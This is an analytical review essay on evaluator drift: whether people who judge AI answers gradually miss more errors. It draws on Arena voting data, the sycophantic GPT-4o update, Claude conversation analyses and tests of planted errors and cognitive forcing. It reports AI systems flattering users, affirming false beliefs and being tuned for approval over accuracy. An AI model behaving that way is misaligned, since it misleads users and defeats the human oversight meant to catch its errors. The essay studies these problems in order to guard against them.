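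Voters can get worse at finding correct answers without changing the ranking. Suppose they compare two models' answers to 100 questions, and only one answer to each question is correct. The stronger model is right on 75 questions and the weaker model on the other 25. Voters who pick the correct answer 80 percent of the time, whichever model wrote it, choose the stronger model 65 times. Suppose later voters stop checking and choose the answer that looks more polished. If that is the stronger model's answer 65 percent of the time, whether or not it is correct, they also choose the stronger model 65 times, but they pick only about 58 correct answers instead of 80.

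An exact match between the two shares in one pair would be a coincidence, but the researchers averaged over many pairs and acknowledge that falls in some could cancel out rises in others. The steady share therefore makes a general loss of discrimination less likely, but it can't rule out a shift from judging accuracy to judging appearance.

Some evidence suggests that voters share a blind spot. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied about 12,000 votes collected over seven weeks in a section of the site for chatbots that search the web and cite sources. In roughly 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it.

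Voters favoured answers with more supporting citations, but they favoured irrelevant citations almost as much (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27 in the researchers' model). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. If every chatbot added irrelevant citations at the same rate, voters' preference for them would not affect the ranking.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer with many citations may also be better in other ways, and voters may be judging something other than accuracy. Three experts who reviewed 100 of the comparisons agreed with the voters 68 percent of the time, excluding ties. The votes cover less than two months, so they don't show whether people used to notice irrelevant citations more often.

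### Recognising AI writing

Using AI can go together with sharper perception. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to decide whether a person or an AI wrote each article. Each AI article had the same title and subtitle as a human one.

On the first 60 articles, five people who often used language models for writing identified 92.7 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the human ones. Four people who did not use them for writing identified 56.7 percent and wrongly flagged about 52 percent, which is close to guessing. These averages correspond to a d-prime of roughly 3.2 for the first group and 0.1 for the second. No one had trained the five frequent users or told them which answers were right, but their majority vote was wrong on only one of the full 300 articles.

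The study doesn't show that using AI gave them this ability. The researchers began with five people, found one who was almost perfect, and recruited four more with similar backgrounds. Those backgrounds included writing and editing experience, which may have helped as much as experience with AI.

Recognising AI writing also differs from finding an error in it. The frequent users relied mostly on word choice and sentence structure. These clues may help distinguish a model's writing from a person's, but readers can't use them to tell a model's correct answers from its wrong ones, because they tend to be the same whether an article is true or false. The researchers did not investigate factual accuracy, and say it did not appear to be an important clue for their participants.

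People also get more feedback on recognising AI style than on finding factual errors. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a draft knows that an AI wrote it, so every draft is a labelled example of AI style. A reader who misses a factual error is usually not told about it. Frequent use could therefore teach people to recognise the style without making them better at finding mistakes.

What they learn may not transfer to a new model either. One of the five frequent users detected 93 percent of GPT-4o's articles even after paraphrasing, but only 17 percent of those from OpenAI's o1-pro. When Russell and colleagues told o1-pro to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, that user detected none of its 30 articles. The user had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. Evaluators who rely on familiar signs of a bad answer could similarly miss bad answers when training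 removes those signs.

Familiarity with AI style might also explain some of the harsher votes on Arena, though no one has tested this. People who have seen the same stock phrases hundreds of times may reject answers that once seemed fresh, even if they notice no more errors than before.

### Length, tone and tuning for the leaderboard

Arena's votes feed a public ranking of models, which gives developers a reason to study what voters like. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, measured the effect of style by adding it to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length as the only feature, the chance that a voter prefers A becomes

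$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + \gamma z)}}$$

where $z$ is based on the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their total, and $\gamma$ is the weight of length in the votes. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens have a ratio of 0.33. The scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ then compare the models with the effect of length taken out.

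Length had a far larger effect than headings, lists or bold text. Adjusting for all four moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Some long answers may deserve to win because they contain more useful detail, and the authors say their analysis can't distinguish this from a preference for length itself.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a 2025 follow-up by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, reported that very enthusiastic answers beat ones with a neutral tone 64 percent of the time. The number of emojis had almost no effect once the analysis accounted for tone and other features.

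Meta used such preferences in 2025, when it entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 model that reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users noticed that the official version did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the leaderboard. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena's operators said Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

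Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the release. Publishing only the best score from many versions selects for approval, and partly for luck. In the researchers' own trial, two identical copies of a model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and two different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Nine other models ranked between those two versions. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies, but other developers could repeat the trial.

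The team also trained three versions of a small model, changing only the share of training data that came from Arena.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-style prompts | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate is against Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o as the judge instead of human voters. The model won much more often on Arena-style prompts but did no better on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test. The experiment didn't measure whether the model's remaining errors were harder to catch, and some of the gain may reflect real skill at the tasks Arena users set.

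If developers tune new models to voters' tastes, those models may also change the tastes. Someone who gets used to long, neatly formatted answers could start rejecting an older model's short, plain ones, even when they are correct. "Both are bad" votes on frozen models would then rise because voters had come to judge answers by the newer models' style. This is one way the proposed loop could work. Chen, Zheng and Zhu adjusted for answer length and still found a rise of 1.59 points a month. But that adjustment assumes length mattered equally throughout, so it wouldn't show whether voters had come to care about it more.

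Their data end in August 2024, before the Llama 4 episode. Arena, as the site is now called, said in February 2026 that it had collected more than 5 million votes. After checking the answers for accuracy, researchers could use the later votes to test whether frozen models with short, plain answers have lost more approval than equally accurate ones with longer, more polished answers.

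## User surveys, conversation records and the GPT-4o update

Arena's log records which answers people preferred, but not whether they checked the answers first. Researchers can ask about checking directly in surveys, but people can only report what they noticed themselves doing.

### What workers report about their checking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. Participants described 936 tasks and said whether they had thought critically during each one. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output.

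Respondents reported critical thinking in 59 percent of the tasks. They counted setting a goal or rewording a prompt as well as checking outputs, so the figure isn't the share of outputs they checked. The survey opened with examples of critical thinking, such as verifying code, which may have prompted some people to say they had done it.

Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking. For someone who would otherwise report it 59 percent of the time, half the odds means about 42 percent. Self-confidence was associated with higher odds, by about 30 percent for each extra point of confidence in doing the task alone and 36 percent for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output.

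People's reasons for not thinking critically included trust in the AI (83 of the 319 responses), trivial tasks (55) and lack of time (44). A sales representative with a daily quota said there was little time to ponder the results. Another 58 people described trouble inspecting the answers, for example because they didn't know the subject. More time might help the sales representative, but it wouldn't help someone who doesn't know enough to judge a translation.

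Evaluating work took less effort with AI in 55 percent of the relevant examples and more in 16 percent. Lee and colleagues point out that less effort could mean that the AI supported people's thinking, that it did the thinking for them, or that they thought less.

### Confidence and the direction of cause

A larger study by Sarah Baldeo of Middlesex University appeared in April 2026 in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*, an American Psychological Association journal. AfroTech's *Study Finds More Reliance on GenAI Is Linked to Lower Confidence* gives the study's title as "Generative Artificial Intelligence Reliance and Executive Function Attenuation" and reports that Baldeo recruited 1,923 working adults through professional networks, online forums and LinkedIn. The participants used AI for simulated work tasks, such as planning under uncertainty.

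According to Black Enterprise's *Those Most Reliant On AI Show Weaker Confidence In Their Own Thinking*, people who relied heavily on AI, especially those who accepted its answers without changes, were more likely to feel that it was "doing the thinking". They also reported less confidence in their own reasoning. Those who edited, questioned or rejected its suggestions reported more confidence and a stronger sense that the work was theirs.

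In a statement quoted in Allwork.Space's *AI Reliance Undermines Confidence at Work, New Study Finds* (2026), Baldeo blames passive acceptance, not AI use itself. But according to the paper, which the same article quotes, participants were told to use the systems "as they normally would", so they chose how passively to use them. People who already doubted their reasoning may have accepted more answers because of that doubt. Baldeo also has a commercial interest in the subject. Her firm, ID Quotient Advisory Group (2026), publicised the study and suggested designing AI systems that prompt users to test their assumptions.

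The two studies found similar associations, but Lee and colleagues use confidence to predict critical thinking, while Baldeo presents active use as a source of confidence. The effect could run in either direction, or expertise could cause both, since experts have good reason to feel confident and know what to check. Checking could also reduce confidence in the AI, because people who check find its mistakes.

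Lower confidence isn't necessarily a sign of worse judgment. Someone who copied an answer and said the AI did the thinking may have accurately described what happened.

### Declines that people would not notice

People can't report an error they missed unless they find out about it later. Suppose an editor finds eight of the ten errors in an assistant's drafts each month. A year later the drafts still contain ten errors a month, but she finds only five. The assistant seems to her to have improved, and she would truthfully say in a survey that she had more confidence in it and saw less need to check its work. She would give the same answers if the assistant had improved, so they couldn't reveal that she was missing more errors.

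People also cannot reliably judge their own results when they use AI. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which people with AI scored higher on logical reasoning tests than people working alone, but considerably overestimated how well they had done.

The same problem limits Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), a survey of health workers that drew attention in June 2026. Lenharo reported its finding that 70 percent of US nurses and 77 percent of doctors worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses in March, according to Wolters Kluwer's note on methods. With samples of that size, the gap between doctors and nurses could be due to chance.

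In the same survey, 68 percent of patients were concerned about deskilling. Patients have no clinical skills to lose, so the question must have measured, at least in part, worry about medicine in general. It didn't measure whether the doctors and nurses had noticed their own skills declining. Results also vary between surveys, and Diagnostic Imaging reports another in which only 39 percent of clinicians were concerned about over-reliance and a resulting loss of skills.

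Health workers catch some of the AI's mistakes, but they cannot say how much misinformation they miss. In a survey by the health technology company Philips, 65 percent reported correcting AI-generated misinformation, according to EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains*.

### Signs of harm in Claude conversations

Records of conversations don't depend on people's memory or insight. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They looked for three kinds of what they call "disempowerment potential": the risk that a conversation would lead users to form false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgments in place of their own, or hand over personal decisions to it.

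A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations unrelated to these risks, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each risk in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, a conversation counted as severe if the AI confirmed a delusion.

More than 95 percent of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their figures as precise.

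Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day that carried this risk. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

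The AI seldom invented the false belief and more often agreed with something the user already suspected. The user then built on that agreement, and the conversation escalated. About one conversation in 2,100 contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Most of these users went on believing it and expressed no regret. The researchers couldn't follow users across conversations, so they don't know how many later changed their minds.

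### An increase over time, in rated conversations

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent.

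Users talked more about high-risk subjects as the year went on, but the rate also rose within those subjects. New Claude models came out shortly before the sharp rise, but the increase took several months, so the models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

A change in who leaves ratings could also raise the share of rated conversations that carry a serious risk. Suppose 100 people rate their conversations, 50 of them to complain about simple failures, and five of the 100 conversations carry a serious risk. If a better model halves the complaints, 75 ratings remain, and the same five conversations make up 6.7 percent of them instead of 5 percent, though none has become more harmful. The study is therefore weak evidence that the problem grew among users as a whole, and no evidence that their judgment declined.

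### Favourable ratings for risky conversations

Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of risk. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people also gave flattering advice higher ratings.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened. Ratings were above average when the user had adopted a false belief, but well below average when the user had acted or made a moral judgment against their own values, probably because the signs of this second harm often included regret. Users seem to have given low ratings only when they recognised the harm.

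This supports the first link of the loop, that selection for approval favours errors people miss. A user who accepts a false belief and clicks thumbs-up has given something very close to a false approval. But each rating covered a whole conversation, so the user may have liked another part of it. Like Cheng and colleagues' participants, users also had no alternative replies to compare.

The effect on training also depends on how a developer uses the ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts to draw out harmful agreement or direction and generated up to 32 answers to each. A preference model (also called a reward model), which they had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, then chose the best. Choosing from more answers didn't change the rate of disempowering ones much. On these prompts, the preference model didn't reproduce the users' apparent liking for such answers,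 but it didn't correct the problem either.

Mitchell and colleagues cite the study as showing that users' beliefs, values and actions drift away from reality while users rate the conversations favourably. That claim goes further than most of the data, which measure the risk of drift. Sharma and colleagues also define disempowerment by what happens to a person in a situation, whether or not they have lost any ability. Someone could leave a conversation with a false belief and still judge the next answer as well as before, so the study doesn't test the loop's second or third link.

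### How ratings helped to make ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it described what had changed in training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

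The update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

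A modest change in the weight given to users' ratings can reverse which answer training favours, even if neither reward changes. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 2 points more than a flattering one, and users' ratings give the flattering answer 3 points more. If ratings make up 20 percent of the total reward, the candid answer scores 1 point higher overall. At 40 percent the two answers score the same, and at 50 percent the flattering answer scores half a point higher.

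These numbers are invented, and neither of OpenAI's accounts compares the update with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. The explanation is still direct evidence that users' ratings went into training a widely used system, as the fourth link requires, but it doesn't show that those users had become worse judges.

### Good test results and a quick withdrawal

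OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Despite the testers' unease, managers released the update because trial users had responded well.

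OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report of a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

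The episode supports the worry that approval can hide a fault. The ratings helped cause the problem, and the trial users' approval then helped get the update released. But the episode counts against the idea that people who use a chatbot every day soon stop noticing its faults. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year, and users still objected within days of the update.

These readings are compatible because the average rating can stay high while a small share of users complain publicly. If one user in 10,000 recognised the flattery and complained, a trial with 5,000 users would more likely than not produce no such complaint. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and if all of them used the new version, 50,000 would complain. After the release, people could also show each other the replies, which trial users had no obvious reason to do. OpenAI says that user feedback was among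 the signals it monitored over that weekend, so feedback helped to reveal the fault as well as to cause it.

### Whether users would have caught a subtler fault

Flattery was a fairly easy fault to spot. Users could see it in a single reply without knowing the subject, it appeared in many kinds of conversation, and it began suddenly enough for people to remember the previous version.

An increase in factual errors would be harder to detect. Suppose an update doubles the share of answers with a false claim from 1 to 2 percent, and users notice one false claim in ten. Someone who asks 50 questions a week would go from noticing one about every 20 weeks to noticing one about every ten. No single user could tell over a weekend that the model had changed. OpenAI might detect the change by pooling reports from millions of users, if they reported the errors they noticed. If training favoured false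 claims that users never noticed, reports from more users wouldn't reveal them.

A fault could also affect too few people to cause an outcry. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, only the gullible 2 percent of users got harmful answers, so the people most likely to complain would not have seen any.

The flattery might have lasted longer if it had grown slowly. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. If each had made the model a little more agreeable, users would have compared each version with one that was nearly as flattering. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before April. Its return to the previous version doesn't show that the earlier version wasn't sycophantic.

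OpenAI's own tests might have detected a rise in factual errors even if users didn't. But before this episode, OpenAI had used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress, not to block releases. It might have released the update despite a bad result, as it did despite the expert testers' unease, especially if trial users liked the new version. OpenAI has since committed to treating such problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when user trials look good.

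## Measures meant to keep evaluators accurate

OpenAI's launch tests examine the model. A company also has to test the people who approve the model's answers if it wants to know whether they still notice errors, and it may have to change how they work.

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to keep overseers accurate. A company could make them think before they accept an output, ask for their approval less often, monitor how well they check, train them, limit their hours, or choose people with the right skills and incentives. They recommend using several of these measures together. They point out that breaks, planted errors and audits can work even when an overseer's judgment is failing, because she doesn't have to notice the problem herself. They argue for these measures but test none of them. Other researchers have tested some, though often on tasks other than judging AI output.

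### Planted errors

A company can slip answers with known errors into a rater's ordinary work and count how many she rejects. Mitchell and colleagues call these items canaries and suggest that a rater who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Repeating the test over months could show whether her judgments are getting worse. Frozen reference pairs like those from Chatbot Arena can't show this, because nobody has established which of the answers are right.

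A single miss means little, since a rater who catches 60 percent of errors misses four in ten on an ordinary day. To detect a fall from 60 to 50 percent, testers need

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4+0.5\times0.5)}{(0.6-0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

planted errors in each of two rounds. The 1.96 keeps the chance of reporting a change that isn't there to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. A fall to 40 percent would take only about 95 planted errors per round, but a fall to 55 percent would take about 1,530.

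If a rater judges 40 answers a day and 5 percent of them contain planted errors, the rater sees two planted errors a day and would need most of a working year to finish one round of testing. A team of 20 would need about two weeks, but the result would be a team average, which couldn't show whose accuracy had declined. Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. With 12 independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46 percent.

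Testers also need to plant answers they know to be right, so that they can separate leniency from poorer discrimination.

### How planted errors differ from real ones

For years, many airports have projected images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage to test whether screeners notice them (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

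The researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from one airport. Judging by their ratings, 34 percent of such images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to recognise fakes could score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

Planted errors in AI answers can also be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automatic checks on an AI that answers questions from a database. The checks blocked 70 to 100 percent of answers with planted errors, depending on the type of error, but only 43.7 percent of the wrong answers the AI had produced itself. This result may not carry over to people, but Dong and colleagues found that experts' catch rate also depended on the size of the planted error.

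Testing raters with planted errors has a serious weakness if training for approval favours errors that people miss, because a rater could keep catching the planted errors while missing more of the real ones. Testers could reduce the problem by planting real errors that raters approved and someone later discovered, but the tests would still leave out errors that nobody has found.

Planting errors can also improve people's performance. People miss a larger share of targets in a search when the targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, and the T was present in only 10 percent of ordinary trials. Students found more of the Ts in ordinary trials when the researchers added trials in which a T appeared more often and told them afterwards whether it had been there.

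In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. If checking AI answers works the same way, planting invented citations might help raters catch invented citations but do little to help them catch errors in reasoning. The finding also suggests that as an AI improves, evaluators could miss a larger share of its errors because errors become rarer, even if the evaluators have lost no skill.

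### Making people think before they accept

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers record their own verdict before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, in which an interface makes people think before they accept a suggestion.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes a trial with 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. In the simple designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they either recorded their own choice first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

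| | Without AI | AI, simple designs | AI, forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist the AI's wrong suggestions, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy barely changed because people with forcing also rejected more of its correct ones. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so recording a verdict first had no clear advantage over waiting.

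*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that cognitive forcing and similar measures reduce overreliance but don't help people judge when to rely on an AI. The trial is compatible with a small improvement in that judgment. Its averages imply that people in the cognitive forcing designs rejected 52 percent of wrong suggestions and about 33 percent of right ones, compared with 36 and 28 percent in the simple designs. That would raise d-prime, a measure of how well people distinguish wrong suggestions from right ones, from about 0.2 to 0.5. The evidence is weak because these figures come from rounded averages.

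Recording a verdict before seeing an AI's answer may protect only that verdict from the AI's influence, not later ones. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, participants always answered before they saw the network's answer, yet these initial answers drifted towards the network's bias over 300 trials.

A newer trial more closely resembles evaluating AI output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, with an error planted in each of three plans. Before giving their final verdict, some people had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to say what would happen if an important step changed, and some did both. The rest only clicked a button to proceed.

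According to the paper's abstract, the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. People who answered it accepted significantly fewer faulty plans than those who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from people who just clicked the button.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, gave the opposite result. The odds of an accurate response were 55 percent lower with the assumptions question than with the button. This analysis also reversed which tasks people did worst on, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards. If so, the question helped, but the trial as published doesn't settle this.

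### Practice, rotation and breaks

To preserve skill, Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. A code reviewer, for example, would write and debug some programs herself. They also suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task.

It is unclear how much practice would be enough. The Polish endoscopists still did nearly half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and their unaided detection rate fell anyway, though AI may not have been the cause. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, if skill fades at the rate used in the earlier example, a person would have to do about 95 percent of her tasks herself to keep her skill at 0.9. The model isn't fitted to data, so the figure mainly shows that occasional practice might not be enough.

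Feedback could make a little practice more useful. Glickman and Sharot's participants improved when they made their own estimates and then saw an accurate answer. Developers can also build practice into the tool, as in the guided maths tutor.

Breaks and shorter shifts address fatigue, not lost skill. Testers could distinguish fatigue from lost skill by planting errors before and after a break. If the share of errors a rater catches recovers within an hour, she was probably tired or inattentive. Mitchell and colleagues propose these measures but do not test them on people who judge AI output.

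### Reviewers whose scores rose

A company can also correct evaluators' mistakes as they work. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, by Luo and Gao of Meta (2026), describes a system for evaluating AI agents that answer businesses' customers. Human reviewers and an AI judge each decide whether a conversation succeeded and, if not, why. The reviewers give their verdict before they see the judge's, a stronger reviewer settles disagreements, and top annotators audit a sample. Conversations with known answers also appear unannounced among the reviewers' ordinary work.

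Luo and Gao score reviewers by their net detection rate, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For faults, this is the share of faulty conversations a reviewer flags minus the share of sound ones she flags. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one who guesses scores 0. A reviewer who flags 80 percent of the faulty conversations and 10 percent of the sound ones scores 0.70.

A low score makes real changes look smaller. If an agent's true fault rate falls by 10 points, reviewers with a steady score of 0.5 will report a fall of only 5 points. An audit can also reveal a failure that other tests miss. Auditors first measured the AI judge this way after it had been in use for more than a year. It scored −0.022 at detecting faults caused by the agent, which is no better than guessing.

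Over four and a half months, the human reviewers' scores rose by 0.11 to 0.16 on four measures, and the AI judge's rose by 0.17 to 0.55. So people who judge AI output for months don't inevitably get worse at it. But the data come from one agent in one locale, with no comparison group. They also don't show that corrections caused the improvement, because in the same months the company revised its guidelines, updated the judge, trained reviewers and changed which conversations it audited.

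The average could have risen without anyone getting better at telling good conversations from bad ones. Regular tests in the wider system led to more than 70 reviewer reassignments. If two of ten reviewers scored 0.05 and the others 0.65, moving those two to other work would raise the average from 0.53 to 0.65.

A change of threshold could have the same effect. An evaluator who catches 60 percent of errors and rejects 3 percent of correct answers scores 0.57. If she becomes stricter, and catches 80 percent of errors but rejects 10 percent of correct answers, her score rises to 0.70, although her d-prime stays at about 2.1.

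Luo and Gao claim only that the human and AI scores rose together. To test the effect of corrections, they would have to give corrections to a random half of the reviewers and have everyone label the same conversations. The scores also stopped rising and stayed roughly flat for another ten weeks, after which the reviewers' labels fully agreed with the auditors'. Luo and Gao take this agreement to mean that the audit could no longer measure the reviewers, not that the reviewers had become perfect.

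### Protecting the training data

If some raters do get worse, developers can limit the effect on the next system by giving more weight to those who do well on known items. When each verdict is simply right or wrong and raters err independently, the best weight for a rater with accuracy $p$ is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rater who is right 80 percent of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41, so the better rater outweighs three of the weaker ones. But accuracy is hard to estimate. On 25 items with known answers, the weaker rater could easily score 50 or 70 percent. Weighting also can't correct an error that every rater misses. Luo and Gao describe using test results to decide who reviews what, but they don't describe a controlled test of whether this produces better training data.

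Raters with little exposure to AI would provide an independent comparison. As the loop-gain example showed, they could slow a decline even if they supplied only some of the labels. But a company might struggle to find skilled programmers who have hardly used AI, and such people may miss things that frequent users notice. In Russell and colleagues' study, people who didn't write with language models could barely recognise AI-generated articles. Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing overseers who have expertise and nothing to gain from approving an output, but they don't ask for people unused to AI.

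Developers can also check approvals against what happened later. If an approved change to a program later needed repair, they could withdraw the credit it had earned in training. But such evidence arrives late, and much advice has no clear outcome to check. Mitchell and colleagues propose auditing past decisions, including by comparing an agent's summary of its work with the log of what it did. They also propose tracking whether an agent's answers become more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue, which could reveal part of the loop as it develops. These proposals are also untested.

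### When people prefer not to check

Checking takes effort, so people may give lower ratings to systems that require it. A developer who trains or selects systems for approval would then tend to remove the measures that keep evaluators accurate.

Evidence on whether people dislike these measures is mixed. In *To Trust or to Think*, participants rated how much they would like to use each system often, and the forcing designs averaged 3.62 out of 5 compared with 3.78 for the simple ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained most from forcing, yet rated it significantly lower than the simple designs. In the trial by Ghosh and colleagues, people found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question but accepted more faulty plans with it.

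Even a slight dislike could matter, because RLHF can amplify a small preference, as the drift-penalty example showed. Training could teach the model to stop advising users to check a source. It couldn't remove a compulsory question built into the interface, but a manager might do so after comparing user satisfaction with two versions of the product.

A company can prevent this by deciding which checks are necessary and comparing only versions that include them. It could also limit cognitive forcing to the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, as *To Trust or to Think* suggests.

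Paid raters are easier to protect than users, because an employer can require them to record a verdict first, take breaks and practise without AI, all of which users would refuse. The main drawback is the time required. At ten minutes an answer, judging 385 answers with planted errors takes 64 hours, and adding an equal number of answers known to be right doubles that. If raters also spent a tenth of their time on unaided practice, the employer would have to pay for about 11 percent more hours to get the same number of labels.

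Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to assess performance. Raters would then have a reason to focus on spotting the test items. Mitchell and colleagues also want companies to drop output targets that discourage careful work.

Raters can still evade the rules by entering a hasty first verdict or copying one from a chatbot. The rules also don't improve users' ratings, since users can click thumbs-up without checking anything. A developer who wants to train on those clicks could ask raters whose accuracy has been tested to judge a sample of the approved answers, then give users' ratings less weight on the kinds of question where the raters find many errors.
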